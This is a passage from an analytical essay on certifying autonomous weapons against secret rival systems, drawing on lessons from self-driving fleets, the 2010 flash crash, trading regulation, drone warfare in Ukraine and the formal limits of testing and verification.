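In August 2024, NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park were honking at one another at night and waking the neighbours. The company had recently added a rule that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it. The rule worked well on the street, where few cars reverse at once, but it caused repeated honking in a car park full of manoeuvring Waymos. As with the two booksellers, each machine followed a sensible rule. But Waymo owned all the cars involved, so it could fix the problem with one update.

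Cars can also delay each other without meeting. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A test of one car at one dead traffic light would probably have missed this fault, which appeared only when a whole fleet needed the same few people.

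### The crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs are a closer match for rival weapons, because they compete, their owners keep the code secret, and they react to one another in fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below its previous close, with much of the drop coming within minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

Two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It begins with an investment company that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with each other.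 In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The selling program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so this trading made it sell faster.

CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed how much blame the selling program deserves. It replied that the program's orders were a small part of the day's trading and that more than half of the contracts were sold while prices were rising again. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Evidently, programs can make a crash worse without changing their usual behavior if they meet unusual selling.

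In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, to create a false impression of supply. He later pleaded guilty. The government said he had contributed to the crash, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the order data and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused it.

The regulators' explanation seems the most plausible, as long as the selling program is seen as one part of the loop and not the only cause. Experts still disagree, even though the exchange had recorded every order from every side. That should worry weapon testers, because after a clash between two secret weapons, each government would have only its own logs and perhaps some wreckage.

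### Testing a program against a market

European Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires a trading firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it or substantially changing it. The firm must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working under stress. European rules do not require firms to show one another their code.

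The firm also has to run a conformance test with the exchange to check that their computer systems work together correctly, for instance when the program sends or cancels an order. This does not test the program's trading strategy. A companion regulation requires exchanges to offer their members a simulator that includes disorderly conditions, but the rival programs in it are still stand-ins for the real ones.

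The firm then starts each new algorithm on a small scale, with preset limits on the number of securities it trades, the number and value of its orders, and the number of exchanges it uses. Every year the firm must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading in real time, receive alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders.

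An American case from 2012 shows why firms need a kill switch. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that sent out a flood of unwanted orders. According to the SEC, this went on for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. While looking for the fault, staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers. A kill switch would have let them stop the orders before looking for the cause.

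### Circuit breakers

During the 2010 crash, a five-second pause helped stop the fall in prices. The Chicago futures exchange had an automatic system that halted trading when the next trades would have moved the price too far, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to stop trading when prices fall sharply. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash did not trigger a halt because the lowest threshold was then about 10 per cent. Separate limits now apply to individual shares. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

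An exchange can use a circuit breaker without knowing why prices are falling or what any program will do next, because it only has to watch the price. The breaker is the closest thing in finance to a safeguard against unknown opponents. But traders know the threshold too. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after a fall of 7 per cent. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

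### What transfers to weapons

Roads and exchanges have advantages that a battlefield mostly lacks:

| | Roads | Exchanges | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | Traffic law | The exchange's rulebook | Law of war, with few rules on how machines should respond to each other |
| Gradual release | City by city | Limits on early trading | Possible in training, but the enemy chooses when to attack |
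| Data on others' behaviour | Millions of recorded miles | Every order | Peacetime recordings and fragments from combat |
| Common venue | Public roads | The exchange's computers | None that both sides control |
| Referee who can halt activity | Regulators can withdraw permits | Exchanges can stop trading at once | None that both sides must obey |
| Opponents who want failure | Rare | Some, within limits | Normal |

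The difference in the last row matters most. Some traders look for weaknesses in rival programs. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how an American broker's program changed its prices after small trades and made money from the pattern. A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them two years later. The traders still needed the exchange to stay open and the broker to keep trading. An enemy may want the weapon to stop working altogether, and can spend more on this than it could ever earn back.

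Models trained on recordings are best suited to simulating civilians and friendly forces in a war. Testers could train simulated airliners, fishing boats and friendly aircraft on real traffic, and measure their realism as Waymo does. Such a simulator would have been useful for testing Patriot, whose worst errors in 2003 involved friendly pilots. It would be much less useful for simulating enemy crews, because peacetime recordings of them omit the behavior they save for war.

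Conformance tests also transfer to autonomous weapons, but only between allies. Two countries that intend to fly their drones in the same airspace can first connect them on a test range and look for errors in how they interact, without having to share their code.

Limits on early use require no cooperation. An army could first field an autonomous interceptor in small numbers, over a small area and with an operator approving each shot, then relax these limits as the record grows. The record will be most reliable for faults unrelated to the enemy, because a patient opponent might hold back its best countermeasure until the whole fleet is in service.

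A kill switch is harder to use on a weapon than in trading, because jamming can cut an army's radio link, whereas a trading firm can rely on its connection to the exchange. Engineers can instead design the weapon to stop attacking unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, but the enemy can then disarm it by jamming that signal. That risk is probably acceptable on a peacetime patrol, since a disarmed drone does less harm than an accidental battle. During an invasion, commanders may well find it unacceptable.

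A cap on firing is the closest equivalent to the price limit that the booksellers lacked. For example, a battery could stop after four launches in a minute until an operator approves more, whatever its software calculates. This would limit the damage from a feedback loop with an unknown system, as a circuit breaker does on a stock exchange. But an enemy who discovered the cap could use it up by sending four decoys before the real attack.

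## How long does a test result stay valid once both sides update their software?

An army that uses software to cap its battery's firing will want to change the cap once the enemy discovers it. But changing the software weakens the evidence from every test of the old version.

Suppose testers measure how the first version of an interceptor, A₁, performs against the first version of an enemy drone, B₁. Once either side updates its software, the result no longer describes the current matchup. After both updates, the army needs to know *h*(A₂, B₂, *e*) but has measured only *h*(A₁, B₁, *e*), usually with a stand-in for B₁.

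A test result can also expire without a software update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. One assumption behind established methods is that a result holds until someone formally changes the system, but this fails for AI agents that store memories. In one of their examples, a command system passes its picture of the battle, including its own guesses, from one watch officer to the next. Nobody retests the system because the software version stays the same, although its behaviour may have changed. A drone fleet that stores the locations where it was jammed would raise the same problem.

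### Update cycles in Ukraine

Most published estimates of how fast drones and jamming change in Ukraine range from a few weeks to a few months. Bronk and Watling (2024) concluded in *Mass Precision Strike*, partly from fieldwork there, that drones need new software, behavioural logic, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian and NATO specialists at an electronic warfare conference put the figure at about eight weeks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites the analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate that new drones and defences appear every two weeks to three months.

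The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. More recent evidence is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, told a forum in Kyiv in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months.

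These are mostly experts' estimates, and they measure different things. A drone may need a new radio setting every few weeks but keep the same engine for years. None of the estimates supports the idea that drone technology as a whole changes every week.

Russia's jet-powered attack drones are a better-documented case. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes them as Russia's answer to the cheap layer of Ukraine's air defence. Early in the summer of 2026, nearly half of them got through, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) gave a similar figure on 6 October. By 3 December, Ukraine's General Staff was reporting that Ukraine intercepted 77.4 per cent of them. Ukraine therefore took about six months to halve the share that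 got through. If the October figure was up to date, most of the improvement came in the last two months.

An interceptor's results against a slow, propeller-driven target would have been little help in predicting how it would do against the jets, but they would still have been useful for any propeller-driven drones Russia kept sending.

Jamming has changed in smaller steps. Russian drones had antennas with 16 receiving elements by 2025. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a Ukrainian expert's warning that 20-element antennas were due that September. In principle, a drone with the newer antenna can suppress jamming from 19 directions instead of 15. A jammer's test results against the older antenna would overstate its performance against the newer one, but they probably wouldn't be worthless.

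A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can make a jamming test irrelevant, because it has no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent. A Russian jammer that cut every radio link in tests could now stop at most 30 per cent of the Guard's drones by cutting their radio links.

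### The race between a test and the next change

Suppose enemy changes arrive at random, every six weeks on average. The chance that a test lasting *T* weeks ends before the next change is then

e^(−*T*/6)

If every change makes the weapon useless and nobody updates it, the average useful time left after the test is six weeks multiplied by that chance.

| Length of test | Chance of finishing before the next change | Average useful time left |
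|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% | 5.1 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 51% | 3.1 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 14% | 0.8 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 1% | 13 hours |

If the enemy updates its system at random every six weeks on average, there is a 51 per cent chance that it has changed nothing four weeks after a test. If the army also updates its own weapon at random at the same average rate, the chance that neither side has changed anything falls to 26 per cent.

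The example is harsher than most real cases because many enemy changes will not affect a given weapon. If only one change in five matters, the average wait for one that does is 30 weeks, and a 26-week test has a 42 per cent chance of finishing before it happens. The enemy may also change its equipment mainly in response to the new weapon. Most of the changes that matter would then come only after the weapon appears, so a long secret test would be much less likely to be out of date when it ends.

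The calculation is most useful for deciding which tests to hurry. Results that depend on the enemy's radio settings may stay valid for weeks, while results that depend on its airframes should last longer. A test of whether a drone obeys its own cut-off switch does not depend on which version the enemy is using, unless jamming can block the command.

### Retesting after an update

The simplest way to avoid starting again after each change is regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests on the new version to check that nothing has broken. Computers can do much of this overnight. But the old tests reflect how the enemy used to behave, so an updated interceptor could pass all of them and still miss a drone that began flying differently last week. Systems that behave differently from run to run also need repeated trials. Richard and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of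 results before and after an update, instead of checking for identical answers.

Engineers can work out which test results an update affects. A new radio driver should not invalidate the results for the warhead's safety catch if the two parts are separate. This is much harder with a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one new decoy can change how it responds to every other object.

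Testers could apply the same analysis to enemy changes by labelling each result with the enemy behaviour it depends on, such as "radio-controlled" or "slower than 200 kilometres an hour". If intelligence officers then reported a faster, jet-powered system, testers would know to withdraw the results that depend on the lower speed. Richard and colleagues similarly propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for them. Both approaches require someone to notice the change.

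Officials could also approve some changes in advance. They might let engineers alter a drone's radio frequencies or navigation filter within set limits, but require a new review for any change to how it selects targets. This would let the army respond to ordinary jamming within days. But countering the enemy's next move may require a change outside those limits, as when jamming pushed drone makers to switch from radio to cable. Many small permitted changes can also add up to a weapon that nobody has tested as a whole.

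In a staged release, an army gives the new version to a few units first. If they make 50 flights without a dangerous failure, the army can claim a rate of such failures below about 6 per cent under the conditions of those flights. Staged release may catch a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet, but it also gives the enemy an early look at the new version, and perhaps a wreck to study.

Monitoring a weapon in use can show that it is getting worse. Suppose a drone normally hits its target 80 per cent of the time. If a countermeasure cuts this to 50 per cent, ten flights may be enough to raise suspicion, since without the countermeasure five or fewer hits would happen only 3 per cent of the time. Commanders would need about 110 flights for an 80 per cent chance of noticing a smaller fall, to 70 per cent, if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A unit that flies ten drones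 a week would take eleven weeks, nearly twice the average gap between enemy changes in the example. Jammed and destroyed drones may also send back no data, so the record can lack the flights that would best reveal a countermeasure.

If an update introduces a fault, engineers may be able to fix it by rolling back to the previous version. But a rollback can also make matters worse, as it did when Knight Capital removed new software from the servers where that software was working. Even a successful rollback brings back every weakness that the update fixed. The enemy does not roll back, so the army may end up with its old version facing the enemy's new one (A₁ against B₂), a combination it has never tested.

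### Fewer testers and faster software

All these methods need people to choose the tests and judge the results. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limits the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. An official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the claimed saving at $300 million a year.

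A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know well. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, which is longer than the average gap between enemy changes in the example above.

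Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. The loss of more than 60 per cent of the civilian staff makes this warning plausible, although staff have an obvious interest in giving it. GAO's summary does not name a weapon that reached troops with such faults, but undocumented faults are hard to identify. GAO also suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of a faster acquisition route, which staff feared the services could use to avoid some tests.

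The Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) has changed its software development rules with *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September. The rules cover everything from office programs to the software embedded in weapons, except early research and prototypes. Developers are to test continuously instead of treating testing as a final gate, and operational testers must accept automated test results and data from systems in use if these are realistic enough. Software must be able to recover or roll back, and the services must monitor how AI-enabled systems perform in operation.

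The instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Tests written by AI need the same kind of review as tests written by people. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers remain fully accountable for the result.

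These rules are sensible, but they deal mainly with the army's own software updates. A new version of the code triggers automated tests. The instruction's testing procedures do not set an expiry date for results or specifically require a new test when an enemy changes its tactics. If an AI model can write a fix for a new jammer overnight, human review may take longer than the programming.

### The case for faster fielding

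The best argument for speed is that slow testing also harms people. While testers spend six months studying a new interceptor, the troops waiting for it must use an older weapon, which the enemy may already be defeating, or none. The new one may be obsolete when it arrives. In the table's example, a 26-week test leaves an average of 13 hours of useful life.

Certification can delay new equipment by months. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a non-profit that helps the Ukrainian army with technology, told The Strategist that her team invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023. Certifying it took nine months, even though the team had written the criteria itself. Bronk and Watling argue that drone regulations in NATO countries, which exist partly to protect other aircraft, slow development so much that those countries cannot use drones effectively.

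*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials in a memo of 5 November 2026 to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". This is a useful correction because test reports rarely include casualties that an unfielded weapon might have prevented. It would be fairer if officials also had to record which tests they had skipped and what could go wrong as a result.

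The argument for testing quickly is weaker for some failures than for others. Troops may be no worse off with an interceptor that misses because its makers rushed it than with none, but they are much worse off if it attacks a friendly aircraft. Evidence about that danger also doesn't expire every time the enemy changes a radio. An army could therefore test performance against the latest countermeasures in days, while taking longer to test how the weapon selects targets and identifies friendly forces.

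Faster fielding also does not require fewer testers. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and invest in red teams and test environments. He warns that deep cuts to its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI. With a six-week cycle, an army needs to run more tests per year, and a smaller staff would probably oversee them less effectively.

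Armies can also try to test weapons against countermeasures the enemy has not yet fielded. Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian technology six months to a year in advance, which would give even a 12-week test time to finish before a likely countermeasure appears. The forecasts will often be wrong, but a weapon tested against five plausible changes should be better prepared than one tested only against the systems the enemy used last month.

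### Combat as a source of evidence

In combat, testers don't need to guess which software version the enemy is using. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) notes that militaries learn a lot about a system's performance after formal testing ends, and recommends including that knowledge in the testing process. Ukraine does this quickly. Two researchers quoted in CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* say that products there can go from prototype to the front line "within weeks". Soldiers can then tell the makers what failed, and the makers can send a new version.

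Troops die in the combat that provides these lessons, and the enemy learns from the same encounters. Combat results also go out of date as quickly as any others. A drone's success against Russian jammers in March is limited evidence of how it will perform in June, and weaker evidence of how it will perform against a country whose jammers work differently.

An army has no combat record against an opponent it has not yet fought. Foreign wars can reveal general weaknesses, such as dependence on GPS, but not how this opponent will respond to this weapon. An army that plans to learn during the war assumes that the war will last long enough, and Steckler warns that the next war may leave no time to adjust.

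Learning from combat is an even worse way to prevent accidental clashes. If the two patrol drones that trigger each other with their radars first meet in a crisis, that encounter may both reveal the fault and start the fighting.

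## Can any certificate bound what happens when two secret systems meet?

Governments would rather find such a fault before a crisis, so they may want a certificate, which is a formal judgement, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Inspectors would have to issue it without examining the other side's drone.

### When reactions multiply

Suppose drone A answers each shot it receives with 1.2 shots on average, and drone B answers with 0.8. If A opens with 10 shots, B replies with 8, and A then fires 9.6. Each full round multiplies A's fire by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies down. If B instead answers each shot with 0.9, each round multiplies A's fire by 1.08. After 50 rounds, A fires one or two shots at a time in the first case and about 470 in the second.

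Engineers call this product the loop gain. It was about 1.27 for the two booksellers' programs. Like each bookseller, A's owners know only their own factor, so they can say only that the exchange will die down if B's factor is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Zames (1966) proved a much more general version in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. A system's gain is roughly the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. If the product of the gains around a loop is below one, the response of the whole loop stays bounded. The systems do not have to respond in strict proportion or in the same way every time, so the theorem could cover erratic software whose reactions never exceed the stated gain.

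A bounded exchange can still do a lot of damage. In the case that dies down, the two drones fire about 450 shots in total. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because an exchange with a loop gain above one may end when one side runs out of ammunition.

The theorem suggests a rule that two rivals could follow without sharing secrets. If each side always answers with less than it received, both factors are below one, and so is their product. But both sides have to count incoming shots correctly. If both drones have a factor of 0.9 but their sensors overcount by 20 per cent, each effectively fires 1.08 shots for every one it receives, and the loop gain rises above one, to about 1.17.

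The rule does not help with the two patrol drones that respond to a radar lock by firing a missile. A response factor compares quantities of the same kind, and there is no natural ratio between a radar beam and an explosion.

Timing can matter as well as strength. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described arms races with a pair of equations in which each country arms in response to the other and holds back because of the cost. He called this treatment a caricature. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study versions with a time lag τ, the simplest of which is:

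d*x*/d*t* = *ky*(*t* − τ) − *ax*(*t* − τ) + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx*(*t* − τ) − *by*(*t* − τ) + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts to the other, *a* and *b* how strongly each restrains itself, and *g* and *h* their hostility. The race stabilizes only if *ab* is greater than *kl* and the lag is below a threshold. For two identical countries, the threshold is π/(2(*a* + *k*)), or about ten and a half months if *a* is 1 per year and *k* is 0.8. Faria and Martynyuk also found that an earlier researcher had overestimated the threshold by a factor of three.

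The model describes arms levels rather than firefights, but weapon designers can still learn from it. The lag is dangerous here because it delays each country's self-restraint as well as its reaction to the rival. If only the reaction were delayed, *ab* exceeding *kl* would be enough for stability, however long the lag. This is a good reason to build a limit on firing into the weapon, where it acts immediately, instead of relying on an order from headquarters.

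### Fitting two contracts together

An assume-guarantee contract can describe a drone's behaviour in more detail than a single number. Two contracts work together only if each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) applies this condition to networks of systems that influence one another.

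The patrol drone's 300-metre warning line, for example, assumed that a rival would fly at no more than 50 metres per second. If the rival's makers guaranteed only a maximum of 60, that guarantee would not satisfy the assumption, even if both sides' proofs were flawless. When an assumption is false, guarantees that did not rely on it may still hold, as *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) explains for a power grid. A proof that the patrol drone stays inside its assigned area would still hold if it assumed nothing about the rival.

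Contracts that match can still rely on circular reasoning. Suppose each drone guarantees not to lock its radar on to the other as long as the other does not lock on first or at the same time. If both lock on at the same time, neither has broken its contract, because each drone's lock cancels the other's obligation. Engineers can prevent this by requiring each drone to keep its guarantee until slightly after the other has broken its own. Then, if neither drone has locked on at the start, neither can lock on first or at the same time as the other without breaking its contract.

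Tan and colleagues warn that such reasoning is not automatically valid. For systems that feed back on themselves, *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) requires the set of guaranteed outputs to include its boundary, so "at most 50 metres per second" would qualify but "below 50 metres per second" would not. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) presents a way to combine contracts automatically, but it excludes two-way loops in which one system's output feeds an input that the other's assumption constrains. Two rival drones form such a loop, so engineers would need a different method for them.

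Tan and colleagues also let neighbouring systems negotiate their contracts without a central designer who sees everything, which would suit rivals. But the method assumes that each system learns through communication what its neighbours are doing, and it offers no protection against a neighbour that misstates its guarantees.

### Any test record fits a worse opponent

Before relying on B's guarantee, A's owners would want evidence that B keeps it. Suppose they could test B itself as often as they liked.

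Even then, no finite set of tests could prove that a machine always behaves correctly. If the longest test has *N* steps, a machine could behave correctly for *N* steps and incorrectly after that, and still pass every test (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

Edward Moore proved a similar theorem in 1956 about black boxes, machines that an observer can operate but not open. Fields (2014) notes in *Building the Observer into the System* that the standard example is a device captured from an enemy. Whatever the observer has recorded, one can construct a machine that fits the record but contains, say, a clock that later switches it to a different kind of behaviour, so its next output can be "a complete surprise".

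An enemy drone could behave peacefully in every exercise and change at a set time, or when it receives a radio code, crosses a certain line or detects a real missile. Let B′ be a policy that copies B in every recorded situation but behaves differently at first contact. The record fits both policies equally well, yet *h*(A, B, *e*) and *h*(A, B′, *e*) can differ as much as physics allows.

This argument would apply equally to a bridge that has stood for a century, yet nobody refuses to cross one for that reason. Engineers can reasonably assume that steel will keep behaving as it has, whereas an enemy keeps some radar and radio modes in reserve so that its systems can behave differently at a moment it chooses.

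The argument no longer applies if testers know that the opponent has at most *m* internal states, because a complete set of tests then exists. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the difference between *m* and the number of states in the specification. If the machine accepts ten different inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly ten. One hidden yes-or-no variable can double a machine's states from 8 to 16, and allowing for those eight extra states would take about 100 million times as many tests.

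Vaandrager and Melse prove that some standard sets of tests catch far more faults than their designers had shown. These tests work even for a machine with many hidden states, provided that all of them are within a few steps of familiar behaviour. A wartime mode that opens only after a ten-digit code is too many steps away. Testers might have to try 10 billion codes to find it, and they could do so only if the enemy gave them access to the machine.

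### What the source code would add

If the enemy also handed over its source code, inspectors would face the limit set by Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. No general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose the property is "never orders a shot". An order to shoot can be added as the last step of any program that contains none. The new program then orders a shot only if the original finishes running. A perfect checker for this property could therefore determine whether any program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

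Having the code therefore does not always overcome the limits of testing. But Rice's theorem does not stop inspectors from proving that one particular program never fires. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" and reject every program that gets this result, although this means rejecting some safe ones. Engineers who want approval can write simple programs that are easy to check, but an enemy has no reason to do so.

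The theorem also does not strictly apply to a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because a checker could in principle go through all of its states. In practice there are too many to check, since a single kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A better solution is to put the limit outside the program. For example, analysing a drone's software is not necessary to establish that it cannot fire a fifth missile if it carries only four.

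### Certifying limits instead of outcomes

A certificate for A can guarantee limits on what A does, but not that A's meeting with an unknown opponent will end well.

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a system could do before an operator is able to correct it. Suppose a weapon carries *M* shots, fires at most *r* shots per second and takes *T* seconds to stop once it starts to go wrong. The number of wrongful shots is then at most about

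the smaller of *M* and *r* × *T*.

A drone that carries 20 shots and fires once every ten seconds can fire about six wrongful shots if an operator can stop it within a minute. If jamming cuts the operator off for a two-hour flight, *r* × *T* rises to 720, and only the magazine limits the drone to 20 shots. A fleet of 500 such drones could fire 10,000 shots.

The table compares several claims that a certificate might make.

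| Claim | What it depends on | Can A's owners certify it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A fires at most 20 shots | A's magazine | Yes |
| A cannot fly more than 60 kilometres | A's fuel and the wind | Yes, with an allowance for wind |
| A answers with at most half the fire it receives | A's software and sensors | Only if the sensors count correctly |
| An exchange of fire with B dies down | Both sides' responses | Only with a reliable limit on B |
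| Neither government escalates | People on both sides | No |

The first two claims would remain true however B's software changed. But they matter less than the last two, because a single shot from A could start a war if B's government answers it with a hundred. Limits on both sides would achieve more. If neither drone can fire more than four shots a minute, the two can fire at most 80 shots in ten minutes.

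### How far people trust testing

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "sufficient confidence", not certainty. Its defenders can fairly point out that no army has ever certified the outcome of a battle. In their view, testing reduces the risk, senior officials check the evidence, and commanders accept the risk that remains. This position is sensible as long as nobody treats approval of a weapon as a forecast of how it will behave against a secret opponent.

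Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, is fairly optimistic about military incentives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that "militaries want their systems to work" and therefore have good reasons to avoid unreliable ones. He adds that worries about validating AI have been a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. His main subject is nuclear weapons, where the reasons for caution are strongest.

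The argument works well for faults that testers can see. If a drone attacks its own side's trucks on the range, its makers will have to fix it. But if two opposing drones pass all their tests and then trigger each other when they meet, neither military will have seen a fault to fix beforehand. Horowitz also expects users to trust some new technologies too much at first. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads people to field an algorithm before researchers have dealt with its safety problems.

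Scharre puts more weight on keeping a person involved in each engagement. In 2003, operators did not prevent Patriot from shooting down two friendly aircraft, but they regained control before the errors could turn into mass fratricide. In the earlier example, an operator who refuses to approve further shots reduces A's response factor to zero, whatever B does.

This safeguard needs time and a working radio link. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operators. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may, in addition, use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may also choose new targets. He thinks the fail-dangerous setting might be justified. But two vehicles with that setting could fight each other if each treats the other's self-defence as an attack.

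In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of use of other autonomous weapons.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably. They criticise a draft text from the UN's talks on autonomous weapons for relying too heavily on testing. Their examples, such as a weapon that ignores an order to withdraw, are hypothetical. Their conclusion that nobody can reliably control these weapons is too broad, since limited fuel and ammunition always impose some control. But Moore's theorem supports their narrower claim that testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave against an unknown opponent.

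Which weapons a ban would cover depends on what their users have to predict. If users must predict how every encounter with a secret system will end, a ban would cover almost any autonomous weapon that might meet another. If they only have to predict the limits of their own weapon's effects, a short-range weapon with a few shots could be acceptable far from civilians. A rule about limits seems more workable because inspectors could check whether a weapon meets it.

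### What rivals could tell each other

Two governments could make their contracts compatible without sharing code by exchanging guarantees such as "our drones stay 500 metres from yours" or "our drones do not lock their radar on to an aircraft that has not fired".

The best guarantees are those the other side can check with its own sensors, such as guarantees about distance and radar use. A promise that a person approves every shot is harder to check because, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is.

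Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would share information about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other about accidents. He thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and he expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Sharing information could also reveal a country's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective in war.

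The United States and China have at least created a way to send such messages. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, so engineers could hardly use it as an assumption in a proof.

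The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments have given experts two years to draft international rules but have not decided whether these will be binding. Binding rules could require every country to observe the same few limits, so rivals would not have to negotiate them in pairs.

A trusted third party could do more by testing two rival systems together. Each government would deliver a sealed copy of its software to a laboratory that neither controls, and the laboratory would report only whether the pair stayed within agreed limits. This would test against the real B, at least in simulation. But the laboratory would need a new copy after every update, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

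Even yes-or-no answers from the laboratory would leak information. A well-chosen question can halve the number of possible settings for the rival's drone, so 20 questions could pick out one setting from about a million. The laboratory would therefore have to choose the scenarios itself and strictly limit the number of tests.

### The incentive to cheat

Each government may gain an advantage if it secretly exceeds its declared limits while the other side observes its own. Suppose this advantage is worth *g* if the cheating stays secret, discovery costs *L*, and the chance of discovery is *d*. Cheating pays on average if

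(1 − *d*)*g* > *dL*, or *d* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

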